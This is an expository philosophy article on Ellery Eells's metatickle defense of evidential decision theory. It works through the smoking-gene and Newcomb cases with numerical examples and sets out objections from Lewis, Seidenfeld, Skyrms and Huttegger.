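# Eells's metatickle defense of evidential decision theory

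## The smoking gene with a felt craving: two decision theories and the first tickle defense

The metatickle defense is an argument in the theory of rational choice that the American philosopher Ellery Eells put forward in 1982 and revised in 1984. It defends evidential decision theory (EDT) against a family of counterexamples. EDT is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected value, weighting each outcome by its probability conditional on the act. In the counterexamples, an act is harmless or even pleasant, but doing it is a sign that something bad is already the case, and EDT seems to recommend avoiding the act merely because it would be bad news. Eells replied that EDT no longer recommends this once agents take account of what they know about their own minds. The name comes from an earlier, simpler reply that relies on the agent noticing a feeling, or "tickle".

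### Acts, states and two ways of weighting them

Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), introduces the framework with an example adapted from Richard Jeffrey, the philosopher who gave EDT its standard form in 1965. A dinner guest has to bring the wine and can carry only one bottle, but has forgotten whether the hosts will serve chicken or beef. The acts are bringing white and bringing red. The state is what the hosts will cook, a fact that the agent doesn't know and that, together with the act, determines the outcome. Each outcome has a desirability, a number for how much the agent wants it: 10 for white wine with chicken, −10 for white with beef, 0 for red with chicken and 10 for red with beef. If the guest gives chicken a probability of 0.6, then white scores 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2 and red scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the guest should bring red.

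But perhaps the hosts will adapt the menu to the wine. Eells now sets the probability of chicken at 0.9 if the guest brings white and at 0.3 if the guest brings red, which gives white a score of 8 and red a score of 7. These are conditional probabilities. P(S | A), the probability of state S given act A, is P(S & A) divided by P(A), where every P stands for the agent's own degree of belief. EDT uses conditional probabilities throughout:

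EDT(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A & S)

Here D is desirability, and the sum runs over all the states. In his chapter *Decision*, Jeffrey calls the result the desirability of the act, and he computes it just as he would for a proposition nobody can affect, such as that the sun will shine tomorrow. An act's desirability therefore measures how welcome it would be to learn that one will do it.

In the second wine example the act influences the state, by way of the hosts' courtesy. A conditional probability can also be high when there is no influence at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has the example of a coin with an unknown bias: heads on the first toss makes heads on the second more probable, but does nothing to bring it about. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should weight outcomes by what the act would cause, and ignore what it merely indicates.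 Where the acts do not affect the states, CDT uses the unconditional probabilities of the states:

CDT(A) = Σ P(S) × D(A & S)

Causal theorists write the general formula in several ways. Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper used the probability that S would obtain if the agent were to do A. Brian Skyrms and David Lewis divided the possibilities by what lies outside the agent's influence and averaged over those. In his *Preface to this edition* (2016) for the reissue of Eells's book, Skyrms recalls that these soon turned out to be the same theory, with some auxiliary assumptions. The short formula is enough for the decisions that troubled Eells, where the state is already in place when the agent acts.

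In such decisions CDT always agrees with the principle of dominance, which recommends doing a dominant act, one that is better than every alternative in every state. The principle can give the wrong answer when the act affects which state obtains. In his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz describes a student who notices that not studying is better if she passes (5 against 1) and also better if she fails (−2 against −8), and concludes that she need not study. She forgets that studying affects whether she passes. If it raises her chance from 0.2 to 0.9, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying −0.6. Eells accordingly restricts the principle to choices in which the act has no causal effect on which state obtains. The restricted principle looks very hard to reject, but EDT seems to conflict with it.

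### The smoking gene

A Newcomb problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, is a decision in which an act is evidence for a state it does not cause, so the two theories seem to disagree. Newcomb's own example involves a predictor and two boxes of money. The medical cases are closer to ordinary life, and the best known concerns smoking.

Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a gene both causes cancer and inclines people to smoke. Smokers would then get cancer more often than other people. Smoking does in fact cause cancer, but philosophers keep the story for its causal structure. Jeffrey recalls that in the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take the hypothesis seriously. Tobacco companies promoted it too, and Schwarz points out that they were assuming people who believed it would carry on smoking.

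EDT seems to imply that those people ought to stop. Suppose half the population carries the gene, and cancer strikes all carriers and no one else. Smoking adds 10 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 100. The gene promotes smoking by producing a craving, which 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers feel. Ninety percent of people with the craving smoke, as do 10 percent of people without it. A carrier then smokes with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a non-carrier with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Because carriers and non-carriers are equally common, P(gene | smoke) is also 0.82 and P(gene | abstain) is 0.18.

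EDT gives smoking a score of 10 − 0.82 × 100 = −72 and abstaining a score of −0.18 × 100 = −18, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the plain probability of the gene, 0.5, for both acts. Smoking then scores 10 − 50 = −40 and abstaining scores −50, so CDT recommends smoking. The difference of 10 is the pleasure of smoking, and it would be the same for any probability of the gene. Smoking is the dominant act, since both carriers and non-carriers are better off by 10 if they smoke. The two theories would conflict even if the correlation were much weaker, because with these desirabilities EDT favors abstaining whenever P(gene | smoke) exceeds P(gene | abstain) by more than 0.1.

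Smoking in this story is a symptomatic act, one that indicates the common cause without producing the bad outcome. EDT does not distinguish symptoms from causes. As Schwarz observes, a follower of EDT should not care whether smoking brings on cancer or only reveals a disposition to it, because the conditional probabilities could be the same in both cases. That seems wrong, since someone who gives up this harmless pleasure suppresses evidence about their health without improving it. In *Causal decision theory* (first published in 1981), Lewis (1988) complained that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news".

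### The craving as evidence

EDT would plainly give the right recommendation if the agent knew their genotype. Jeffrey works this out for a less extreme version of the story, in which the gene raises the probability of cancer only from 0.01 to 0.2 and the probability of smoking from 0.5 to 0.9, and the smoker initially gives the bad gene a probability of 0.3. The probability of cancer is then 0.093 for someone who continues to smoke and 0.025 for someone who quits, and on Jeffrey's desirabilities continuing scores 1.8 less than quitting. If the smoker becomes certain about the gene, continuing scores higher than quitting, by 4.2 if the bad gene is present and by 4.96 if it is absent. EDT would therefore recommend smoking whatever a genetic test showed. But the smoker has not had the test and so, as Jeffrey remarks, is not certain either way.

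The evidentialist needs some other fact that the agent does know and that stops smoking from being further evidence of the gene. In the numerical example, the craving is an obvious candidate, because the gene leads people to smoke by giving them a craving, and people generally know whether they have one. For an agent who feels the craving, the probability of the gene rises from 0.5 to 0.9 before they choose whether to smoke. Smoking doesn't raise it further, since P(gene | craving & smoke) and P(gene | craving & abstain) are both 0.9. EDT now scores smoking at 10 − 90 = −80 and abstaining at −90, and recommends smoking. For an agent who notices no craving, the gene has probability 0.1 on either act, so smoking scores 0 and abstaining scores −10.

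| What the agent knows | P(gene), given smoking / abstaining | EDT: smoke / abstain | CDT: smoke / abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the craving | 0.82 / 0.18 | −72 / −18 | −40 / −50 |
| That the craving is present | 0.9 / 0.9 | −80 / −90 | −80 / −90 |
| That the craving is absent | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0 / −10 | 0 / −10 |

The term for this relation is screening off. A fact T screens off an act A from a state S when, given T, the act no longer changes the probability of the state:

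P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

If something the agent knows screens off the acts from the states, the conditional probabilities in the EDT formula equal the unconditional ones in the CDT formula, so the two theories must agree. EDT therefore gives the right recommendation even though the person with the craving is still unsure whether they carry the gene.

This is the simple tickle defense. Its defenders hold that the smoker should not use the figures in the first row of the table, 0.82 and 0.18, because they leave out the craving the smoker feels while deciding. Those figures would suit a statistician who has data on a stranger's smoking but not on the stranger's cravings. Adding the craving is legitimate because, on Eells's account of decision theory, an act is rational only relative to the agent's information, meaning the beliefs and desires the agent actually has, and a smoker's information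 normally includes how the smoker feels.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld traces the reply to a footnote in the 1969 paper in which Robert Nozick made Newcomb's problem known. Nozick imagined a man choosing between an academic's life and an athlete's, who may have inherited a fatal disease along with a tendency to choose the academic life. In the footnote he admitted that the example does not quite work, because preferring the academic life ought to be as strong a sign of the tendency as choosing it. A man who already knew his preference would then learn nothing more from his choice. Nozick wrote that a better example would need a tendency that people could estimate only from the man's parents' genes or his actual decisions, not from his preferences, but he was not sure that anyone could work out the details coherently. The evidence in his example is a preference, which is closer to what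 Eells would use than any bodily sensation.

### What a craving cannot do

The simple defense succeeds only if the gene influences smoking entirely through the craving. In the example, people who feel the craving smoke at the same rate, 90 percent, whether or not they carry the gene, so their smoking gives no further evidence about whether they carry it. Suppose instead that the gene also weakens the will, so that carriers with the craving smoke 95 percent of the time and non-carriers with the craving only 45 percent. Nine in ten people with the craving still smoke, but among them the probability of having the gene is now 0.95 for those who smoke and 0.45 for those who abstain. EDT therefore recommends abstinence again, since abstaining has an expected utility of −45 and smoking has one of −85.

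The more basic difficulty is that the gene need not produce a craving, or any other feeling the agent can notice. It might incline people to smoke by making them a little less afraid of illness, or by making the arguments for smoking seem slightly better than they are. Nothing the agent feels then distinguishes carriers from non-carriers, so the correlation between smoking and the gene remains, and EDT still wrongly advises against smoking. Even if realistic genes do produce cravings, EDT should not have to rely on that fact to get the smoker's choice right, since Eells himself stresses that Bayesian decision theory applies as much to the deliberation of the ignorant and inexperienced as to that of the expert.

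### Eells's aim

Several philosophers concluded that EDT is false. The reasons to resist that conclusion have to do with the theory's avoidance of causal notions. Lewis grants that the noncausal theory is "simple, elegant, powerful, and conceptually economical" before adding that it is not quite right. Schwarz explains some of the appeal. EDT uses conditional probabilities, which are ratios of two of the agent's degrees of belief, and avoids the notion of causal influence, which is so contested that Bertrand Russell wanted the word "cause" removed from philosophy. EDT also values acts by the same rule as everything else, so choosing rationally is choosing what one finds most desirable. Defenders of CDT have to allow that a rational agent sometimes chooses the less desirable of two acts.

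Eells took an unusual position in this dispute. He agreed with the causal theorists that it is rational to smoke the harmless cigarette and to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he disagreed that EDT therefore has to be abandoned. Skyrms remarks that Jeffrey, the architect of the evidential theory, also never joined those who defended its apparent conclusions, and thought that CDT gave the right answer. Eells thought that EDT only appeared to recommend the wrong acts, and that it too gave the right answer when properly applied. He called its rule the principle of maximizing conditional expected utility, or PMCEU.

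The first three chapters of *Rational Decision and Causality* set out Bayesian decision theory, and the fourth presents the counterexamples and tries to clarify their causal structure. In the fifth, Eells examines the new causal theories and argues that a successful defense of PMCEU would have important advantages over them. He gives this defense in the sixth and seventh chapters, "Common causes, reasons and symptomatic acts" and "A general defense of PMCEU", and returns to Newcomb's problem in the eighth. Eells sets out to show that PMCEU gives the correct prescriptions in the alleged counterexamples "and in general", and that these are the same as those of dominance and CDT. A felt craving could not support so general a claim. Eells replaced it with a metatickle, a proposition describing the agent's own beliefs and desires, because he thought a common cause could hardly influence a rational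 choice except through those beliefs and desires.

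## The smoking gene without a craving: Eells's argument of 1982 and the objections to its premises

Suppose the gene produces no craving or any other feeling. It must still affect what people do, and Eells asked how it could affect someone who chooses rationally. Decision theory suggests that it must change the person's probabilities or desirabilities, because a rational agent does whatever scores highest given those. Eells adopts this as an assumption in a passage that Huttegger (2023) quotes in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Eells writes that a common cause leads a rational person to the symptomatic act "by causing him to have such beliefs and desires" that a rational evaluation favors that act.

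A carrier might, for example, enjoy tobacco more than other people or mind the prospect of illness less. The metatickle, T, describes all the agent's beliefs and desires, including these, so every agent to whom decision theory applies has one.

### From self-knowledge to independence

Khan (2023) puts the argument into symbols in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the gene, A the act of smoking and S the illness.

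1. The gene leads a rational agent to smoke only by giving the agent certain beliefs and desires, and the agent believes this.
2. Among people with the same beliefs and desires, carriers are therefore no more likely to smoke than non-carriers: P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).
3. Near the time of decision the agent knows their own beliefs and desires, so P(T) = 1. T then drops out of the equation, which leaves P(A | C) = P(A | not-C). Independence is symmetrical, so smoking is not evidence of the gene either: P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).
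4. Smoking bears on the illness only through the gene. Since smoking is no longer evidence of the gene, it is no longer evidence of the illness: P(S | A) = P(S | not-A).
5. The conditional probabilities in the EDT formula now equal the unconditional ones, so EDT recommends the dominant act, which is to smoke.

The move from gene to illness uses a standard rule of probability. If smoking makes no difference to the illness once the genotype is fixed, then

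P(S | A) = P(S | C) × P(C | A) + P(S | not-C) × P(not-C | A)

and the same equation holds for abstaining, with not-A in place of A. When P(C | A) equals P(C | not-A), the two results must be the same.

The agent has to believe the hypothesis about the gene because all these probabilities are the agent's own degrees of belief. If the gene really worked by making people's hands reach for the packet, but the agent was sure that it worked through desires, the argument would still hold. If the gene worked through desires, but the agent was sure that it moved people's hands directly, EDT would still give the agent a reason to abstain. So causal beliefs matter a good deal to the defense because they shape the probabilities, even though the formula for EDT contains no causal notion. That is how Eells could be a leading defender of the view that, in the words of *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*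 (1988), CDT is "superfluous".

Eells called these assumptions idealizations, and he relaxed them in "A general defense of PMCEU", the seventh chapter of his book (1982, reissued 2016). The chapter covers decisions with any number of states and acts, whether or not they are Newcomb problems. Eells gives a probabilistic analysis of the agent's beliefs about the causal relations between acts and states, and offers two theorems indicating that EDT gives the right prescription wherever CDT does. His main argument relies on CDT being plausible when its expected values are calculated with an appropriate division of the possibilities, so the defense gives no reason to smoke that is independent of CDT.

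In 1982 Eells also assumed that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, which means that the effects are correlated but become independent once one knows whether the cause is present. This assumption fails if, for example, the gene has a mild and a severe form, and the severe form produces more smoking and more cancer. Smoking is then a sign of the severe form, and hence of cancer, even among people who know they carry the gene. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober 1986) defended EDT without assuming a conjunctive fork. The example suggests why the defense may not need that assumption. If both forms of the gene influence the choice only through beliefs and desires, an agent who knows their own beliefs and desires learns nothing from smoking about which form they have, or whether they have the gene at all.

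### Genes that change how people decide

Two people with the same beliefs and desires can still choose differently, because one follows CDT and the other follows an unsophisticated version of EDT. A gene could conceivably affect which theory a person follows. Suppose that, among people with the agent's beliefs and desires, half carry the gene, and that 80 percent of the carriers and 20 percent of the others smoke. The probability of the gene is then 0.8 for an agent who smokes and 0.2 for one who abstains. With the desirabilities used earlier, 10 for smoking and −100 for cancer, EDT recommends abstaining if these two probabilities differ by more than 0.1.

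Eells therefore also needs the premise that the common cause does not alter the agent's decision rule. In a passage that Khan quotes, Eells assumes that the agent believes any such influence is too small to matter, and that whatever made the agent rational, such as training or genetic make-up, "will be overwhelming" by comparison.

That is believable for a gene that affects how much people enjoy nicotine, but harder to accept for common causes in general. Eells himself lists genes among the causes of rationality, and an agent could reasonably suspect that some gene makes people slightly careless in weighing arguments. Because carelessness is neither a belief nor a desire, T as Eells describes it would not include it.

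One could repair the argument by adding the decision rule to T, so that the agent knows how they decide as well as what they believe and want. This helps an agent who applies the rule without error. But the more T contains, the closer it comes to determining what the agent will do, and EDT has a problem if T determines this completely.

### The rejected act and probability zero

An agent who knows T, knows which rule they follow and is certain to apply it correctly is certain to smoke if T makes smoking the best act. Carriers and non-carriers with these beliefs and desires then all smoke, so the equation in step 2 holds, with both sides equal to 1, but abstaining has probability zero.

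To compare the two acts, EDT needs the probability of illness given abstaining. On the ratio definition that Eells uses, this is P(S & not-A) divided by P(not-A). Both numbers are zero, so the ratio is undefined and EDT cannot assign abstaining an expected utility. The screening off that was supposed to make EDT favor smoking therefore prevents it from comparing the two acts.

One remedy is to keep a small probability that the agent will do something else. Eells suggests something like this in a 1984 passage that Huttegger quotes, where he expects the probability of an act at the moment of choice to be "either very close to 1 or very close to 0". The ratio then exists, but its value depends on what the agent believes about the rare exceptions.

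A small change in those beliefs can reverse the recommendation. Suppose the agent's probability for the gene, given T, is 0.9. People with these beliefs and desires nearly always smoke, but 1 in 1,000 carriers and 1 in 100 non-carriers abstain through some slip. The probability of abstaining is then only 0.0019, but the probability of the gene is about 0.47 given abstaining and 0.90 given smoking. EDT scores abstaining at about −47 and smoking at about −80, so it recommends abstaining.

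Eells would have to assume that slips are unrelated to the gene. The assumption is natural, but the agent's reasons do not explain slips, so the hypothesis that the gene works through beliefs and desires supports the assumption only if it is extended to irrational behavior.

Huttegger's mathematical model of deliberation has the same gap, which he fills by continuity. Where an act has probability zero, he lets the probabilities conditional on it change as they do when the act has an arbitrarily small probability. This defines the model's behavior at the boundary by extending it from nearby cases, where one still has to assume that the act is losing its value as evidence. One could instead treat conditional probability as basic, as Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi did, rather than define it as a ratio. The probability of illness given abstaining can then have a value even if abstaining has probability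 zero. But the axioms alone do not fix that value, and an evidentialist would need a further reason to set it equal to the probability of illness given smoking.

### Can a calculation be evidence?

There seems to be a simpler way to avoid zero probabilities. People often know what they believe and want before they have worked out what to do. Until then, both acts are still possible as far as they know, and their knowledge of T might already have removed the connection between smoking and the gene. On this picture, the agent learns by calculating which act T favors.

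Seidenfeld objected that a coherent agent, one whose degrees of belief obey the probability axioms, cannot learn anything in this way. Most people would have to compute the hundredth digit of the square root of 2 to learn what it is. But the digit follows from mathematics alone, and a coherent agent gives every mathematical truth probability 1 from the start. The scores of the acts likewise follow from the agent's probabilities and desirabilities. An agent who knows T and is certain to follow a particular rule would therefore already be certain of the act, with no interval between knowing T and knowing which act T favors.

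This is a serious difficulty for Eells because his argument relies on the same axioms at every step. If the agent satisfies them and T settles the act, the rejected act has probability zero. If the agent has yet to discover what T favors, they don't fully satisfy the axioms. Ian Hacking and Daniel Garber, whose work Eells lists in the references of a 1985 conference paper, tried to describe agents of this second sort by studying how Bayesian theory might allow for people who do not know all the truths of logic. Real people surely do learn by calculating, but a defense that depends on this no longer defends EDT in its standard form, and it would have to establish the independence of act and gene within the revised theory.

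Seidenfeld also worried that agents who can fully predict their own acts may have nothing left to choose. Someone who is certain that they will smoke may seem to have finished deliberating, or never to have had anything to deliberate about. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued more generally that agents should not assign probabilities to the acts they are choosing among, while Alan Hájek has defended the practice. Huttegger sets the debate aside and assumes that such probabilities make sense. Eells must also assume this, because his ratio has the probability of the act as its denominator.

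The worry about choice looks less damaging than the one about undefined probabilities. Someone can be certain that they will not insult their host at dinner and still be able to do it. They are certain because they know their own reasons, which also explain why they choose to be polite. An agent's certainty that they will smoke could rest on their reasons in the same way. But this shows only that the agent still has a choice, and abstaining still has no score.

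### Agents who do not know their own minds

In his 1981 paper, which Huttegger quotes at length, Lewis grants Eells that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he denies that decision theory should be "limited to apply only to the fully rational agent", since one can also ask what a partly rational agent ought to do. Such a person's choices may be influenced by things other than beliefs and desires, or the person may be unable to tell, before acting, exactly how strong these are.

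A numerical example shows how much self-knowledge EDT may require. Suppose the gene works through a desire for smoking worth 10, with the same percentages as the craving in the earlier example. The exceptions again have nothing to do with the gene. Under EDT, an agent who has the desire and is certain of it should smoke. Now suppose the agent has the desire but is not quite certain of it.

| Agent's confidence that they have the desire | P(gene), given smoking / abstaining | EDT: smoke / abstain |
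|---|---|---|
| 98 percent | 0.898 / 0.776 | −79.8 / −77.6 |
| 99 percent | 0.899 / 0.833 | −79.9 / −83.3 |

At 98 percent EDT recommends abstaining, and at 99 percent it recommends smoking. Eells's defense therefore requires the agent to have nearly perfect self-knowledge in this example, and it would require even more accurate self-knowledge if the illness were worse or the pleasure smaller. CDT recommends smoking in both rows, because smoking is the dominant act however well the agent knows their own desires.

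Huttegger replies to Lewis that every normative decision theory idealizes. CDT requires agents to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be too much for ordinary people. He thinks we should compare the best versions of the two theories and treat whether people can live up to them as a separate question. He adds that nobody can be guided by a decision theory without access to the probabilities and desirabilities it uses.

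This is a reasonable way to compare theories for ideal agents. It does not quite answer Lewis, however, because in this case EDT depends more on its idealization than CDT does. A smoker who is confused about many causal relationships will still get the right recommendation from CDT, as long as they believe that smoking does no harm. EDT can give the wrong recommendation if the smoker is even slightly uncertain about their own desires.

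Eells's own account of decision theory makes it harder for him to dismiss agents who don't know how strong their desires are. He divides decision making into acquiring information and using it, and regards the theory as primarily about using it. An action can therefore be rational without being "prudential", which also requires the agent to have acquired information well. Finding out how strong one's desires are looks like acquiring information. If so, a person who hasn't yet found out can still choose rationally, and EDT should give them the right recommendation.

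People may know their own minds better than Lewis supposed. Huttegger cites Robert Stalnaker, who found it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs to which they had no introspective access. Stalnaker allowed that people cannot always put their beliefs into words. "If beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs", he wrote, and Huttegger applies the point to deliberation, which need not be fully conscious or articulate either. Eells had already tried to distinguish conscious from unconscious beliefs in his seventh chapter. Stalnaker's point answers one objection to the metatickle, that smokers cannot recite their own degrees of belief. But it doesn't show that their unconscious estimates are accurate, and in the example a difference of one percentage point changes what EDT recommends.

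Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter criticized the tickle defense in "Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong" (1983). The paper was reprinted in a 1985 collection on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, where Jackson added a postscript on the metatickle version. Eells replied to both of them in the same volume.

Lewis's other kind of partly rational agent makes choices that have sources besides beliefs and desires. Such a person could know T perfectly and still find that smoking is evidence of the gene. Huttegger sees nothing irrational in believing this about oneself, but he calls it a peculiar position. He says that people act "with integrity" when their choice depends only on their probabilities, their desirabilities and a decision rule they regard as correct. Someone who thinks that a gene influences their choice in some other way does not regard themselves as acting with integrity,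 and sees the choice partly as an observer would. Huttegger therefore limits his defense of the metatickle approach to agents with integrity, whom he considers the most natural subjects for decision theory. That may be so, but a smoker who suspects that the gene has weakened their willpower still has to decide whether to smoke.

The smoker's self-knowledge also doesn't help a friend who does not know the smoker's beliefs and desires. The friend should still treat smoking as a sign of the gene, and so would find it better news if the smoker abstained. *Defenses and conservative revisions of evidential decision theories* (1988) uses third-person cases against Eells. It argues that even ideal evidential and causal agents would choose differently in some Newcomb problems with no dominant act, and would hope for different things in some cases where somebody else acts. The friend's hope isn't obviously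 mistaken, since hoping for good news differs from trying to manage it. But EDT was attractive partly because it values acts by the same rule as every other fact, and under that rule the smoker and the friend can want different things for the smoker even if they care equally about the smoker's pleasure and health.

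## Newcomb's problem: whether deliberation removes the evidence

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the person would take that box alone. The person knows all this and believes the predictor is very reliable.

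| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is the dominant act, since it brings $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. The choice cannot affect a forecast that the predictor has already made, so CDT recommends two-boxing. EDT seems to recommend the opposite. Huttegger sets the probability of the million at 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. If desirability is simply the number of dollars, the scores are

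EDT(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

EDT(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

### Where the metatickle comes from

Eells expected self-knowledge to reverse this result, for the same reason as in the smoking case. The predictor must rely on some feature of people that also influences their choices, and Eells assumed that such a feature influences rational people's choices only through their beliefs and desires.

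Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups with different beliefs and desires. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in one group and two-boxing for everyone in the other, and 90 percent of each group do as forecast. Across the whole population, the probability of the million is then 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing, as in Huttegger's example. But people who know which group they belong to also know whether the million is there, so their choice gives them no further evidence about it. EDT then scores two-boxing $1,000 higher for everyone.

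It is less clear what the two groups could be. Nearly everyone who faces the boxes wants more money and knows the rules, so one-boxers and two-boxers may have similar desires and beliefs about the set-up and differ mainly in how they reason about it. Huttegger calls this part of the argument its "most glaring gap", because Eells does not specify in his basic version whether the metatickle describes the attitudes people start with or those they reach by thinking.

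In 1981, Jeffrey gave a similar defense, in which an agent acts on the probabilities and desirabilities they have at the end of deliberation. The choice may be evidence about the million when the agent starts to deliberate, but by the end the agent knows the attitudes that will produce the choice, so making it adds no further evidence. This version doesn't need an account of a common cause, but it requires deliberation to end in the state Jeffrey describes, and Skyrms argued in 1982 that it often would not.

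### Skyrms's objection

Skyrms noticed that deliberation about the boxes involves a feedback loop. An agent who leans toward one-boxing has some evidence that the predictor foresaw this and put the million in the box. That evidence can change the scores of the acts, and the new scores can change which way the agent leans.

Let x be the agent's probability of ending up with both boxes, and let d be the evidential gap between the acts:

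d = P(million | one box) − P(million | both boxes)

Let d be the probability that the million is there given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is there given two-boxing. In Huttegger's example, d starts at 0.8. The EDT score of one-boxing minus that of two-boxing is 1,000,000 × d − 1,000, so one-boxing scores higher exactly when d is greater than 0.001.

Skyrms assumed that x moves toward whichever act currently scores higher. If the gap d stayed at 0.8, x would fall toward zero and the agent would take one box. But the metatickle defense implies that d shrinks as agents learn about their own attitudes. Skyrms granted this and assumed that d falls continuously to zero as x approaches 0 or 1, because agents who are nearly certain what they will do have learned nearly everything about why they will do it.

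A simple curve with this shape is d = 3.2x(1 − x), used here only to make the arithmetic easy. It does not come from Skyrms or Huttegger. The gap d is 0.8 when the agent is evenly divided between the two acts and zero when the agent is certain of either one.

| Probability of two-boxing (x) | Evidential gap (d) | Act with the higher EDT score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | One box, by $799,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.288 | One box, by $287,000 |
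| 0.01 | 0.032 | One box, by about $30,700 |
| 0.001 | 0.0032 | One box, by about $2,200 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00032 | Both boxes, by about $680 |

An agent who starts out evenly divided moves toward one-boxing until x, the agent's probability of two-boxing, is about 0.0003, where the acts tie. Two-boxing scores higher just below that point and one-boxing scores higher just above it, so any small change in x is reversed. Deliberation therefore stalls there, with the agent about 99.97 percent sure of taking one box. The acts also tie at about 0.9997, but that tie is unstable, and only agents who start above it become certain of two-boxing. On this curve, the metatickle defense works only for agents who were already practically certain to take both boxes.

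The agent would stall with any continuous curve on which the gap is well above 0.001 in the middle and falls to zero at both ends, because the gap must pass through 0.001 on the way. The payoffs affect where this happens. With $100,000 in the transparent box, the acts tie when d is 0.1, and the same agent would stall at an x of about 0.03. With more than $800,000 in it, two-boxing would score higher at every x.

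Skyrms's agent never becomes certain what to do, because the remaining evidence for the million is just strong enough to balance the extra $1,000. Skyrms wrote that such an agent is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Since the acts tie, EDT arguably permits both, whereas CDT rules out one-boxing. The two theories therefore still disagree, even though Skyrms granted Eells and Jeffrey that the evidence disappears once the agent is certain.

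### Eells on urgency, and on whether CDT has the same problem

Eells replied in *Metatickles and the Dynamics of Deliberation* (1984). According to Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Eells had in mind an agent who calculates the scores of the acts, leans toward one, recalculates given that leaning, and continues until nothing changes. Eells argued that this process would eventually make acts independent of any state that the agent does not think they influence. Sobel accepts this for the sake of argument, and agrees that EDT would then recommend the right act wherever that act is dominant, as two-boxing is. Sobel's own objection concerns choices with no dominant act, such as the popcorn problem.

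To avoid the stall Skyrms described, Eells gave up the assumption that deliberation simply moves toward the higher-scoring act, but he still let the evidential gap shrink to zero as the agent approaches certainty. He also gave the agent a feeling of urgency. People want to reach a decision, some sooner than others, and late in deliberation this desire makes them avoid indecision. Eells argued that such agents end up taking both boxes.

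Huttegger objects that urgency is not part of EDT. The metatickle defense was supposed to change the theory as little as possible, but whether someone rushes or procrastinates is a fact about the person that does not appear in their preferences among the outcomes. Huttegger therefore thinks that Eells in effect created a new theory of deliberation with some evidential elements. Counting the unpleasantness of delay among the agent's desirabilities would not break the tie if delay is equally unpleasant whichever act the agent finally chooses, because it would then lower both scores equally.

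Huttegger adds in a note that it is unclear why urgency would lead to two-boxing rather than one-boxing. This seems to me the more damaging objection because Skyrms's agent is already almost sure of taking one box and would stop wavering soonest by taking it.

In a 1985 conference paper titled *Causal Decision Theory*, Eells considered three versions of the metatickle defense. He found weaknesses in all of them, though he thought one was stronger than the other two. He also conceded, in a remark that Sobel quotes, that a decision theory should apply "to less sophisticated agents". But he denied that these weaknesses favored CDT, and he used an example to argue that CDT needs a metatickle defense too.

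*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* discusses Eells and Harper's simpler version of the example. The agent has three possible acts, and a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

| | Predictor forecast C | Predictor forecast not C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If the agent starts out 60 percent confident that the predictor forecast C, CDT scores A at 3.4, C at 3.2 and B at 2.4, and so recommends A. But an agent who is about to choose A has strong evidence that the predictor did not forecast C. If the agent's confidence that the predictor forecast C drops to 5 percent, B scores 2.95 and A only 1.2. An agent about to choose C would have strong evidence that the predictor did forecast C, and would prefer A. Only B still looks best to an agent who is about to choose it. Eells and Harper considered B the right choice, and faulted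 CDT for sometimes recommending A or C.

*Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* replies that CDT makes no mistake here. If the agent's confidence that the predictor forecast C is above one half, the agent should choose A. An agent who learns something while deliberating should use it, and can do so by applying CDT to the new probabilities. Whether agents acquire such information is a separate question from how they should then evaluate their options.

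I find this reply persuasive. Even if Eells were right, the comparison would not help EDT much in Newcomb's problem. Reflection matters to a follower of CDT in the three-act example because it changes the probability of the forecast. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever the probability of the million.

### Thinking on when the acts tie

Huttegger's 2023 model keeps Skyrms's assumption that the agent moves toward the act with the higher score, but replaces his assumption about when the evidence disappears. Huttegger points out that Skyrms has the evidence disappear as the agent becomes certain about the act, although people can understand their own attitudes completely and still be undecided. Skyrms's agent also stops deliberating while the choice is still evidence about the million, and so has not yet reached the self-knowledge that Eells described.

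In the new model, the probability of the million given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing move toward each other throughout deliberation, even when the acts tie. Once they are equal, they stay equal. Huttegger calls the set of states in which they are equal the "Eells-Jeffrey manifold".

An agent who starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 will at first lean toward one-boxing, as in Skyrms's model, while the gap between the two probabilities closes. If the gap halved at every step (an invented rate), it would be about 0.0016 after nine steps, and one-boxing would still score higher by about $560. After ten steps it would be about 0.0008, and two-boxing would score higher by about $220. Deliberation therefore continues past the point where the options tie, with the agent leaning more and more toward two-boxing as its advantage grows toward the full $1,000.

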